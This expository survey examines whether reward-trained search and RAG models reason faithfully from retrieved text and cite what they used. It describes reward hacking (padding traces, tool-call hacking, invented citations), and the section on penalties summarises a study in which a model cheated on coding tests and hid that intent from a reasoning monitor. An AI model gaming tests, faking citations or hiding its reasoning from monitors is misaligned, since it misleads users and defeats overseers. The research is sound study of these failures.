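They tested agents that other researchers had trained. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the agents' queries and their use of retrieved text, and software checked whether the answer appeared in the last thought. The table shows results for 7-billion-parameter agents on Natural Questions (NQ), a set of questions that people typed into Google.

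| Agent | Correct answers | Query follows from thought | Thought uses retrieved text | Answer appears in last thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 48.0% | 93.5% | 68.5% | 80.8% |
| Search-R1 with a format reward | 48.8% | 90.6% | 24.1% | 3.2% |
| ReSearch | 39.6% | 86.9% | 70.7% | 87.7% |
| DeSA | 46.8% | 62.7% | 25.5% | 57.5% |

The two versions of Search-R1 are almost equally accurate, but the one trained with an added reward for following the required format uses the retrieved text in its reasoning far less often. Zhou and colleagues read its traces and found that it often went straight from one set of results to the next query without discussing what it had found. It also tended to keep searching until it reached the limit and had to answer.

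Models with similar accuracy can therefore produce very different traces. But the comparison does not show that rewarding correct answers caused the difference, because only the version with the added format reward scored so low. Zhou and colleagues also did not score the models before reinforcement learning, so Search-R1's 68.5% could be an improvement or a decline. Even when a model ignores the search results in a thought, it may still use them in its answer, because they stay in the context window.

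To strengthen the links, the researchers trained Search-R1's base model with a method they call VERITAS. The reward is

*R* = *r* + 0.05*u* + 0.02*a*

where *r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *u* scores the use of retrieved text, and *a* scores whether the last thought contains the answer. They left out the link from thought to query because the agents already did well on it. A 14-billion-parameter reward model supplied *u*. It had learned to imitate the verdicts of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it agreed with one of the researchers on 91 of 100 examples.

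Across seven sets of questions, the use of retrieved text rose from 60.8% with the outcome reward to 69.3% with VERITAS. The share of answers that appeared in the last thought rose from 80.8% to 87.0%, and accuracy rose from 43.1% to 44.5%. The same reward model that supplied *u* also scored the results, so some of the increase in the use of retrieved text may come from learning what that model scores highly. The improvement was uneven across the question sets. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, accuracy rose by 3.7 points, but the use of retrieved text rose only from 34.9% to 35.6%.

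The timing of the extra reward mattered. When Zhou and colleagues rewarded the use of retrieved text from the start of training, that score reached 76.6% and accuracy was 43.3%. When they phased the reward in after one pass through the training data, the score was 69.7% and accuracy was 44.7%. They call the early version reward hacking because they think it made the model concentrate on the extra reward instead of exploring ways to answer. But that model was no less accurate than the one trained for correct answers alone. Its traces may really have become better supported, though checking this would require human raters or a different judge.

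### Supported steps before and after training

Pham and colleagues did measure support before training. Alongside the GRACE benchmark, they trained three Qwen3 models with GRPO on questions from the same four datasets. One version of each model earned a reward for word overlap (F1) between its answer and the reference answer. The other version's reward also included the share of its reasoning steps that a 4-billion-parameter reward model classified as supported. Both versions lost a point if they did not use the required format.

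The table gives F1 scores for answers and the average share of steps that each of two larger judges considered supported.

| Model and reward | Exam questions, F1 | Wikipedia questions, F1 | Supported steps, Qwen judge | Supported steps, Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, before training | 50.7 | 17.7 | 67.7 | 68.2 |
| 1.7B, answer only | 53.5 | 39.1 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| 1.7B, answer and steps | 56.0 | 40.1 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
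| 4B, before training | 69.5 | 49.1 | 77.3 | 74.3 |
| 4B, answer only | 70.2 | 53.8 | 77.7 | 75.6 |
| 4B, answer and steps | 72.3 | 55.2 | 78.7 | 76.2 |
| 8B, before training | 69.7 | 53.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| 8B, answer only | 73.5 | 60.2 | 76.1 | 77.5 |
| 8B, answer and steps | 73.9 | 63.5 | 79.1 | 79.8 |

With the answer-only reward, the smallest model gave much better answers to the Wikipedia questions, but its steps became less well supported. The 8B model's steps also lost some support, while the 4B model's gained slightly. Pham and colleagues report no repeated runs, so changes of a point or two could be due to chance. The results suggest that an answer-only reward can make steps less well supported, at least in a very small model, but they don't show that it usually does.

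This score can also drop without the trace becoming less useful. A trace that restates clause 31.2 and stops is fully supported, even if the tenant asked for the last day she could post her notice. A model that learns to attempt the calculation will sometimes make an error. Before training, the 1.7B model answered the Wikipedia questions so badly that it may often have just restated the evidence and stopped.

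Adding the step reward improved both the answers and the steps at every model size. Compared with the answer-only reward, it raised the supported share by about 9 to 11 points for the 1.7B model, 1 point or less for the 4B model and 2 to 3 points for the 8B model. These gains are more convincing than those of VERITAS because the judges in this table are different from the reward model. But the judges are not fully independent of it, since the Qwen judge helped label the reward model's training examples.

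A model could raise its share of supported steps by padding its trace. A trace with one unsupported step out of four scores 0.75. Adding four steps that only restate the lease raises the score to 0.875, although the unsupported step is still there.

### Cutting a trace where support fails

Even one unsupported step can matter if later steps build on it, so Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, measured how many reasoning traces had no unsupported sentences. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answer questions about supplied news articles. According to a model judge, the articles supported 67.4% of its answers, but only 6% of its traces had no unsupported sentences.

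These two figures are hard to compare because an answer is short and a trace is many sentences long. When this model answered correctly, about 21% of the sentences in its traces were unsupported. If unsupported sentences occurred independently at that rate, only about 6% of 12-sentence traces (0.79¹²) would have none. The low figure therefore doesn't mean that nearly every sentence in the traces was unsupported.

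Some of those sentences also have little to do with the answer. To find the sentences that affected it, Nie and colleagues masked them one at a time and measured how much less probable the answer became. They took the sentence with the largest effect, found the earlier sentence that most affected it, and repeated this step until they reached the article. In 39.1% of traces, every sentence on this path was supported. For Qwen3-1.7B, the articles supported 92.0% of answers, but every sentence was supported in only 28.4% of traces, and every sentence on the path was supported in 52.9%.

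The researchers then tested whether the unsupported sentences could lead to unsupported answers on other questions. For cases in which the answer was right but the trace contained an error, they had GPT-5.2 write new questions designed to bring out the same error. The 1.5B model gave unsupported answers to 59.5% of these questions, and Qwen3-1.7B to 48.8%. For each case, the researchers had kept whichever of five questions produced the most errors, so these rates show that someone can exploit such mistakes, but don't measure how often they would mislead an ordinary user.

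Their training method, FaithRL, uses Vectara's entailment model HHEM to check each sentence of a trace against the source. When it finds an unsupported sentence, the software cuts the trace just before it and has the model continue from there. Suppose the model writes:

"Clause 31.2 covers ending the lease. It requires three months' notice. The answer is three months."

The software keeps the first sentence and discards the rest. The model might now continue "It requires six months' notice" and answer correctly. Training then compares two attempts that differ only after the cut. If the original earns *R* and the new attempt earns *R*′, the opening they share gets their average:

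(*R* + *R*′) / 2

The new ending gets (*R*′ − *R*)/2 more than this average, and the original ending gets the same amount less. With rewards of −1 for the wrong answer and +1 for the right one, the shared opening gets 0, the original ending −1 and the new ending +1. The model therefore learns where the reasoning went wrong, whereas ordinary GRPO would penalize every part of the wrong attempt equally.

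If both attempts reach the right answer, their outcome rewards are equal, so FaithRL also scores the sentences directly. In a trace with a correct answer, each supported sentence earns +1 and each unsupported one −1. In a trace with a wrong answer, every sentence gets −1, even if it quotes the lease accurately. FaithRL shares this fault with ordinary outcome rewards, although the comparison between the two attempts partly makes up for it.

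Scoring sentences directly led to padding, which a reward for supported steps encourages. When asked which of two films had the director who was born earlier, the 1.5B model repeatedly stated who had directed each film. Nie and colleagues therefore reduced the reward for supported sentences that closely repeat earlier ones, deducting 0.2 for the first repeat, 0.4 for the second, and so on until the sentence earns nothing.

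For comparison, they trained the same models using GRPO with a reward only for correct answers. The table shows averages over five sets of questions. A model judge not used in training decided whether each answer was supported.

| Model and measure | Before training | Correctness reward | FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B: supported answers | 66.2% | 77.3% | 79.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B: answer F1 | 44.9 | 38.7 | 62.3 |
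| Qwen3-0.6B: supported answers | 81.3% | 80.0% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B: answer F1 | 60.2 | 63.7 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B: supported answers | 90.1% | 81.8% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B: answer F1 | 69.3 | 69.9 | 73.7 |

The correctness reward had no consistent effect on whether the answers were supported. Support rose by 11 points for the 1.5B model, fell by 8 for Qwen3-1.7B and barely changed for Qwen3-0.6B. The 1.5B result is odd because training for correct answers made that model's answers less accurate. Its F1 fell even on HotpotQA, which supplied some of the training questions, so something else may have gone wrong in that run.

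Nie and colleagues report that the correctness reward made the 1.5B model's traces worse. As training went on, the articles supported more of its answers, but more of its traces contained at least one unsupported sentence. Length could be part of the reason, since a longer trace has more chances to include an error. The model generated about 1,030 tokens per sample during training with this reward, three times as many as with FaithRL. Separating out the effect of length would require the error rate per sentence, which the researchers give only for the original model and the FaithRL model. FaithRL lowered that rate from 21.0% to 7.5% in traces with correct answers.

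The correctness reward also raised the share of supported answers on the questions designed to bring out old errors, from 40.5% to 52.9% for the 1.5B model and from 52.3% to 62.2% for Qwen3-1.7B. FaithRL reached 65.5% and 68.1%, respectively. Despite these gains from the correctness reward, Nie and colleagues describe the correctness-only results as severe failures.

### Does the answer depend on the trace?

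All these tests compare written steps with a source. A model that guessed "six months" and then wrote an accurate account of clause 31.2 would pass them. To test for process-faithfulness, researchers have to change the trace and see whether the answer changes.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, stopped traces early. They cut each trace after every token in turn, forced the model to answer at once, and recorded how probable it found the answer it had originally given. If *p* is that probability after the whole trace and *p*ₖ the probability after the first *k* of its *T* tokens, their measure of causal importance is

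CIR = (1/*T*) Σ JS(*p*ₖ, *p*)

where the sum runs over all the cuts. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which grows as the two probabilities move apart:

JS(*p*ₖ, *p*) = *H*((*p*ₖ + *p*)/2) − (*H*(*p*ₖ) + *H*(*p*))/2

*H*(*x*) = −*x* log *x* − (1 − *x*) log(1 − *x*)

Suppose the model gives "six months" a probability of 0.9 after the full trace. If the probability at an early cut was only 0.1, the divergence is about 0.37 (using natural logarithms). If it was already 0.85, the divergence is about 0.003. A score near 0 therefore means the model's answer was set before it wrote the reasoning.

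Their other measure, sufficiency, tests whether someone else could follow the trace. The researchers remove the answer from the trace and ask GPT-4o-mini to work out the answer, once with the original question and once without. The trace counts as sufficient if both attempts give the same answer. Sufficiency measures clarity, which is different from support and process-faithfulness. For example, a trace can lead a reader clearly to "three months" when the lease requires six.

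Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 kinds of automatically generated exercises, such as rotating a grid of numbers or solving a small sudoku. Causal importance fell in 19 of the 40, and sufficiency fell in 17. At the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 in 18 of them. In one extreme case, a Llama model trained on a number puzzle ended up writing only "reasoning process here", a placeholder from its instructions.

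The likely reason is that the models could solve some of these exercises without writing out any reasoning. To test this, the researchers trained another copy of the model to answer directly. On exercises where both measures ended below 0.15, the copy that reasoned first was about 5 percentage points less accurate on average than the copy that answered directly. On the rest, it was 18 points more accurate. When reasoning doesn't help the model answer, rewarding only the outcome does nothing to keep that reasoning useful.

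When training greatly improved accuracy, it also tended to improve the traces. Causal importance and sufficiency both rose reliably on exercises where accuracy increased by more than 50 points. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. The model presumably needed to write out its work to solve these problems.

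None of the 40 exercises involves answering from documents, so the share that declined cannot be applied to the tenant's case. The explanation may still hold. A model can probably read clause 31.2 and answer "six months" without writing any reasoning. It is more likely to need a written calculation when it has to combine a notice period, a changed end date and a rule about posting. Training on single-clause questions might therefore leave the trace with little influence on the answer, while training on harder questions might increase that influence.

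A low score for causal importance also does not prove that the trace is misleading. The model could take the period from clause 31.2 before writing anything, then report doing so. The written steps would accurately describe where the answer came from, even though they did not cause it.

Yu and colleagues found two ways to make the answer depend more on the trace. One was to train the model, before reinforcement learning, to imitate good reasoning traces written by o3-mini, but not its answers. They did this for eight exercises on which both measures had ended near zero.

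| Example traces | Causal importance after training | Sufficiency after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | about 0.18–0.28 | about 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Final accuracy also rose from about 30% with no examples to 50–63% with the larger sets. The model may have been unable to produce useful reasoning on these exercises until it had seen examples of it.

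The other remedy, which required no example traces, was to add one of the measures to the outcome reward. Rewarding either causal importance or sufficiency generally improved both, while accuracy stayed about the same. A model might have earned the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its trace, so the researchers also scored the traces after removing paraphrases of the question, and the improvement remained. A similar check would be useful for causal importance, because a model could raise that score by becoming less sure of its answer at the start, without reasoning any better.

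### Do reasoning models become less faithful?

Yu and colleagues' tests remove the end of a trace. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) instead put false reasoning at the start and let the model continue. For example, if the model normally concludes that the lease requires six months, the tester might begin its trace with an argument for three months.

Han and colleagues count the model as faithful if it meets two conditions. Its original output and its continuation of the false reasoning must both be consistent, meaning the model never changes its position without identifying what was wrong. The false reasoning must also change the model's later reasoning or answer. A model that reads the argument for "three months" and then answers "six months" without comment fails.

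By this definition, however, a model also fails if it openly rejects the false argument and returns to "six months", because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed. Most users would prefer that response. Most of the failures came from inconsistent continuations rather than a lack of influence.

Across 12 open models and seven kinds of task, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful. To see what training contributed, Han and colleagues took two 7-billion-parameter models and compared versions of each released at different stages of training.

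| Training | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Supervised training | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7% | Not tested |
| Supervised training, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

Reinforcement learning after supervised training lowered the score by 13.7 points for MiMo and 10.5 for Olmo. Reinforcement learning alone left MiMo's score almost unchanged. The researchers suggest that rewards for correct answers and proper formatting don't discourage unexplained changes of position. In line with this, when they scored outputs from four DeepSeek-R1 models with a published reward for step-by-step reasoning, inconsistent outputs averaged higher (0.67) than consistent ones (0.63).

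Two families of models are a small sample, and the developers may have changed the training data between stages as well as the reward. Some of the decline could also reflect better error correction, because a model that has learned to recover from a bad start will more often return to its original answer. This test counts that return as a failure whether or not the model explains the change.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, reached the opposite conclusion about reasoning models. They added misleading hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option. When the hint changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged its influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without R1's reasoning training. They also found signs that training on predicted human preferences makes models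 less likely to acknowledge such influences.

These results can both be true. Chua and Evans compared a reasoning model with an ordinary one, while Han and colleagues compared a model that had already learned to reason from examples with the same model after reinforcement learning. Learning to write long traces could make a model much more likely to mention a hint, and later training on outcomes could still weaken the link between its reasoning and its answer. The tests also differ, since one checks whether the trace mentions a real influence on the answer and the other checks whether the model follows or contradicts false reasoning already in its trace.

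The evidence is therefore too mixed to support a general claim that RLVR makes reasoning less faithful. A better test would be to train copies of one model on the same document questions with different rewards, and measure the faithfulness of each copy's reasoning before and after training. Yu and colleagues come closest to this test, and their results depend heavily on whether the model needs its written reasoning to succeed.

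### When a penalty hides the problem

Training can also grade the reasoning trace, which outcome rewards don't cover, but a model penalized for what it writes there can continue the same behaviour and stop mentioning it.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks, where it sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model read its reasoning traces, and the researchers penalized those that revealed cheating. With enough of this training, the model still cheated often, but its traces no longer revealed the intention to cheat. The researchers therefore advise against strong training pressure on reasoning traces.

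Step rewards could have a similar effect. Suppose a language model guesses the notice period and writes "Leases of this kind usually require six months". An entailment model would mark that sentence as unsupported. The language model could learn to read the lease before it answers. It could also learn to keep guessing, then look up clause 31.2 and write "Clause 31.2 requires six months". Either change would earn the step reward, but with the second, the trace would no longer show that the model had guessed.

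Baker and colleagues wanted the trace to reveal cheating, so a trace that hid it no longer served that purpose. A step reward is instead meant to produce steps that the documents support, which a reader can check without knowing how the model reached them. For example, the tenant can check "Clause 31.2 requires six months" against the lease. That sentence is more useful to her than a general remark about leases, provided she does not take it as proof that the model relied on the clause.

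The form of the reward may matter too. VERITAS adds a small bonus for thoughts that use the retrieved text. FaithRL instead penalizes each unsupported sentence, even when the answer is correct, so training directly favors leaving such sentences out. This makes it closer to the penalty in the OpenAI experiment.

FaithRL also improved the accuracy of the answers, which would be surprising if the models had only learned to hide their guesses. But the tests of VERITAS, GRACE's step reward and FaithRL check only the text the model wrote, so a model that stopped writing down its guesses could score as well as one that stopped guessing. Baker and colleagues, by contrast, could tell that the cheating continued because it showed in the model's actions, even when its trace did not reveal it.

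## Do models trained for correct answers cite the sources they used?

The tenant usually sees no reasoning trace, only an answer with a citation, such as "The tenant must give six months' written notice (clause 31.2)". She can look up the clause and confirm that it supports the answer, but a post-rationalized citation would pass the same check.

Published citation accuracy figures usually measure how often the cited page supports the claim, not how often the model took the claim from that page. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that commercial systems' accuracy by this measure ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search on a benchmark of 100 research tasks.

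In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether six open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, drew their answers from the passages they were given. They asked each model 800 factual questions, with five retrieved passages per question. When a value such as a year appeared in both the answer and the passages, they replaced it throughout the passages with a false one and asked the question again. If the model repeated the original value, they counted the claim as coming from parametric memory.

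By this measure, between 1.2% and 15.7% of claims came from memory, depending on the model. In the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of those claims still had a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages.

The rate depends on the size of the date change. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% for changes of 2 to 5 years, 8.2% for 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% for 120 to 200 years. It is reasonable for a model not to rely on a passage that misdates an event by more than a century, so the highest rate partly reflects resistance to obvious errors.

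Entailment models did no better than chance at identifying the claims that came from memory. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to post-rationalization, which produces citations that pass a check for support. That explanation fits ordinary use but not their test, where the edited passages contradicted the remembered dates. A good classifier should have detected the contradiction, so the result may reflect these classifiers' poor handling of changed dates more than post-rationalization.

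### Planting four words

Wallat and colleagues earlier tested citations by adding text instead of changing facts. They took short phrases from the answers of Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built to answer from documents, and appended each phrase to a passage the model had not cited for it. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but uncited, and 55% when the model already cited it for something else. The researchers did not measure how often the model would have cited these passages without the added phrase.

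In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with that control. Their models received five passages and had to end every sentence of the answer with exactly one citation. Software copied four consecutive words from a sentence of the answer to the end of a passage that the sentence did not cite. The model then answered again, and the researchers checked whether the matching sentence now cited the altered passage.

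One question was who plays the Joker in "Batman: The Dark Knight". The model answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage about Ledger that describes him playing the part in the 2008 film. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there and the added words don't name the part he played. In the lease, this would be like adding "six months' written notice" to the end of clause 12, on repairs, and seeing the citation move there from clause 31.2.

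To find how much of the effect came from the added words, Khan and Bhuyan subtracted the result of a no-planting control:

attributable rate = (share that cite the passage with the words added) − (share that cite it without them)

The main version of the test added the words to a retrieved passage that the sentence had not cited. Removing the words restores the original input exactly. Because the model always chose the most probable token, it would then repeat its original answer, in which that sentence did not cite the passage. The control rate is therefore zero, and the whole effect comes from the added words.

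The control matters much more when the answer already cites the passage elsewhere. If any citation of the passage counts, the base model cites it in 100% of cases without the added words, because the test used only passages the model had already cited. Adding the words lowers the rate by 10 to 21 points, to between 79% and 90%. Without the control, the model would seem to be following the added words at that rate, but the rate comes entirely from how the passages were selected. When only the citation on the matching sentence counts, the added words have an effect of 10.6 to 19.7 points, but only one of the four datasets had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

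This shows why the test by Wallat and colleagues needed a control. It does not refute the 55% they reported for such passages, because they looked for citations attached to the planted phrase.

A third version replaced an uncited passage with one from a different question before adding the words. This required new control runs, in which the unrelated passage appeared without the added words. Models cited it in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

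### Comparing search agents with their base model

Khan and Bhuyan used the main version of the test to compare Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it using RLVR. The table shows how often each model's citation followed the added words.

| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
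| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents was detectably better than the base model on any dataset. R-Search was 3.0 points worse on RAGTruth (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8 points), and the other 11 differences could be due to chance. This is unsurprising, because training did not reward any of the agents for citing the passage it had used, although it did give R-Search some reward for steps in its search.

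The study would probably have detected a change of about 7 points, but could easily have missed a smaller one. On NQ, the confidence interval for Search-R1 runs from 6.9 points better to 4.2 points worse, so training could have roughly halved the base rate of 14.0% without producing a clear result. The RAGTruth results are more precise and rule out an improvement of 1 point or more for any agent, though the base rate there was already low.

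Khan and Bhuyan also gave every model the same five passages instead of letting the agents search, so that differences in searching would not affect the comparison. But the agents had learned to search over several turns in a different format, and they may cite differently when they have chosen the documents. The unfamiliar format may explain why Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model. Each model's citation rate excludes the questions it declined. The study also had no copy of the base model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so it can't isolate the effect of the reward.

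Khan and Bhuyan count a citation as unfaithful whenever it moves to the passage with the added words, but the test does not show where the answer came from. The model may have learned from the Ledger passage who played the Joker, then cited the wrong passage. A model that answered from memory could also pass the test by continuing to cite the Ledger passage. Khan and Bhuyan point out that a model citing the altered passage might be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the added words are there. The rates are better read as a measure of how easily matching words can move a citation.

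*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on simple questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, and copied internal values from one run into the other to see which ones changed the decision to cite. An early signal that the question and the document mentioned the same thing, such as Uganda, had a strong effect. The model's internal representation of its answer was not among the strongest influences. The model may therefore choose its citation partly by matching names, alongside the process that produces the answer. Each question asked for one fact and came with a single document, so citing may work differently in longer answers.

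Khan and Bhuyan propose, but have not tried, adding their test to training and penalizing the model whenever its citation follows the added words. The check takes little compute and needs no model judge, but a model could learn to ignore stray phrases at the end of a passage without learning to cite what it used.

### Searches that make no difference

An agent can also look well sourced simply because it has searched. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes *tool-call hacking*, in which an agent earns its reward by issuing searches in the required format and answering correctly, while its reasoning does not depend on what the searches return.

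Ma and colleagues replaced the text of search results with the single word "content". DeepResearcher, an agent trained with rewards for format and correct answers, often continued as though it had found the information it needed. They report seeing this consistently, but give only one example and no rate. The result fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that some search agents seldom discuss the text they retrieve.

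Ma and colleagues also treat overuse of one tool as a sign of tool-call hacking. When they trained DeepResearcher with more tools, it made 94.6% of its calls to web search and 3.2% to the tool that opens web pages. This is weaker evidence, because search results alone may answer many of the questions, and an agent can use one tool almost exclusively and still rely on what the tool returns.

Their remedy requires the agent to state, after each search, whether the results helped and which ones it used. Software records how probable the model finds the word "yes", written here as *q*. It then replaces the cited results with unrelated text and records the new probability, *q*′. The agent earns

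*q* − *q*′

Suppose the agent cites clause 31.2 as helpful with a probability of 0.9. The software then replaces the clause with unrelated text. If the probability drops to 0.3, the agent's reward is 0.6, but if it drops only to 0.88, the reward is 0.02. When the agent has said that the results did not help, the software instead replaces one of them with a plausible passage written by a model and rewards a rise in the probability.

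The full reward also covers valid citations and the final answer. Early in training, the answer's score depends mostly on whether a judge finds it supported by the cited evidence. As accuracy improves, more of the score depends on correctness.

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this method. According to a model judge, it was 4.2 to 10.6 points more accurate than DeepResearcher with the same extra tools on seven sets of questions. But they had first trained their model to imitate GPT-5's searches, a step that DeepResearcher's training did not include. Imitation alone gave much lower scores, so reinforcement learning helped. To find out how much the new reward contributed, they would have to train the same imitation-trained model with rewards only for format and correct answers.

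The reward for losing confidence also depends on the agent's judgment of its search results, not on its answer. An agent could learn to report accurately that a text is irrelevant and still answer from memory. And because the plausible passages may be false, the agent could be rewarded for becoming more confident in a passage that wrongly gives the notice period as three months.

### Asking for citations when there are no documents

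A model can also look well sourced by inventing its sources. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested whether training encourages this. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and methods before running the experiments, which makes it harder to present a chance finding as a prediction.

The 900 questions covered US case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third concerned well-known sources, a third concerned real but obscure ones, and a third had no real source to cite. The models received no documents, so they had to recall sources or invent them. The study therefore tests whether models invent sources, while Khan and Bhuyan's concerns how models choose between real passages.

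Naboulsi compared four versions of each of three open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. One version was the base model, trained only to predict text. The other three came from successive stages of post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. Each version answered every question under several different instructions. The table shows the estimated share of answers with at least one invented citation.

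| Versions | No instruction about citations | Asked for at least two citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The two changes differ by 47.8 points, or by 33.5 points without Naboulsi's correction for some invented citations that the automatic checks had accepted as real. Asking post-trained models for a longer answer without mentioning citations had a much smaller effect, so length does not explain most of the increase.

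Base models often cited nothing at all, even when asked, so their low rate does not mean they were more careful. The base version of OLMo-2, for example, gave a citation in only 5.3% of its answers across all the instructions, compared with 76.3% for the final version. When Naboulsi added three more models, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B behaved like a post-trained model, and its rate of invention rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when it was asked for citations. The overall difference was still 41.5 points.

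A more specific prediction failed. Naboulsi expected that if models invent sources because training has rewarded answers that look sourced, invention would increase most steeply during training for obscure sources, where a real citation is hard to recall. Invention on those questions rose from 4.8% of answers in the base versions to 56.7% in the final ones. But this rise was not significantly steeper than the rise for well-known sources, and across the 15 models it was estimated to be slightly less steep.

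The timing also gives little reason to attribute the increase to RLVR, since most of it had already appeared after supervised training. Compared with the base versions, the odds of an invented citation were 10 times as high after supervised training, 17 times as high after training on human preferences, and still 17 times as high after the final stage, which was RLVR for two of the three original models.

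Instruction following is a simpler explanation than reward hacking. Post-training teaches models to follow instructions, so a model told to give two sources will give two, even if it has to invent them. Naboulsi acknowledges that the study can't separate the two explanations, and answers the question in its title with "possibly, but not proven". Settling it would require changing the reward during training and measuring the effect on citations.

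Another experiment suggests that a careless reward could make the problem worse. Naboulsi trained a simple judge on surface features, such as the number of citations and how plausible the authors' names looked, without checking whether the sources existed. It scored the post-trained answer higher than the base answer in 85.8% of pairs, but in only 51.6% when both had the same number of citations, so it was mostly rewarding the number of citations. The study does not show that developers used such a judge to train these models.

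The exact percentages are uncertain because a model classified many of the citations as real or invented, with some errors. In a sample chosen to include many invented citations, 78% of those the model classified as invented really were. Naboulsi alone labelled that sample. Such errors are unlikely to account for a difference of more than 40 points.

### Rewarding a chain of cited facts

If a reward counts citations without checking them, a search agent could cite every document it retrieves. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) calls this "citation hacking" and discourages it with a penalty for irrelevant citations. *Chaining the Evidence* is stricter and rewards an agent only for cited pages that establish facts needed to answer the question.

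One of its training questions starts with an organization that raises money for three health bodies. The clues lead to a hospital, a city known for its stone buildings, a bus station and a highway, and the question is who took over a scenic road in the early 1970s. An agent trained with an outcome reward identified the road from the last few clues and correctly answered "St. Lawrence Parks Commission". It had suggested Ottawa as a possible city but never determined which city was meant. An agent trained with the new reward gave the same answer, but also identified the city as Kingston, Ontario, and cited pages for the earlier clues.

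Before training, a language model splits each question into single facts, with placeholders for whatever the agent has to find. For example, one fact might be "*E*₁ is a hospital in *E*₂", where *E*₂ stands for the city. The researchers call these facts rubrics. After each attempt, a model judge and some software apply three checks to every fact:

- The agent's final response must name everything that the placeholders stand for.
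- The cited pages must support the completed fact.
- The fact must connect to the final answer, either directly or through other supported facts.

The last check prevents an agent from earning credit for a true but irrelevant fact. If the agent names a hospital in another city, the cited pages may support that fact, but no chain of facts will connect the hospital to the road.

The evidence score, *s*, is the share of facts that pass all three checks. If *r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the total reward is

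0.7*r* + 0.3*r*(*s* / *s*ₘₐₓ)

where *s*ₘₐₓ is the best evidence score among the attempts at that question. A correct answer with the best evidence earns 1, one with half as many established facts earns 0.85, and one with none earns 0.7. A wrong answer earns nothing.

The researchers trained two Qwen3 models, first on example searches and then by reinforcement learning with either this reward or an outcome reward alone. During reinforcement learning, the agents' contexts could hold up to 64,000 tokens. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of difficult search questions.

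| Model and training | Accuracy with up to 64,000 tokens | Accuracy with up to 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, examples only | 22.8% | 30.3% |
| 4B, outcome reward | 27.8% | 28.7% |
| 4B, outcome and evidence reward | 32.8% | 36.6% |
| 30B, examples only | 29.3% | 37.6% |
| 30B, outcome reward | 35.6% | 37.0% |
| 30B, outcome and evidence reward | 38.2% | 43.0% |

At the shorter limit, the outcome reward improved both models, and the evidence reward added about 5 points for the smaller one and 2.6 for the larger. At the longer limit, the models trained with only the outcome reward did slightly worse than before reinforcement learning, while those also given the evidence reward scored about 8 and 6 points higher than with outcome-only training. The researchers attribute this to the outcome reward teaching the agents to take shortcuts. Consistent with this, those agents made fewer searches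 and other tool calls as training went on, while the agents with the evidence reward eventually made more.

The evidence reward also led the agents to establish more facts. In a set of questions that every version of the 30B model solved, the average question contained 10.1 facts. The model established and connected 4.5 of them before reinforcement learning, 4.0 after training with the outcome reward, and 5.2 after training with the evidence reward. The decline with the outcome reward is small, but it is direct evidence that training for correct answers can make an agent establish fewer of the facts behind its answer. The increase with the evidence reward is less surprising because that reward was based on the same measure, and the model still left about half the facts unestablished.

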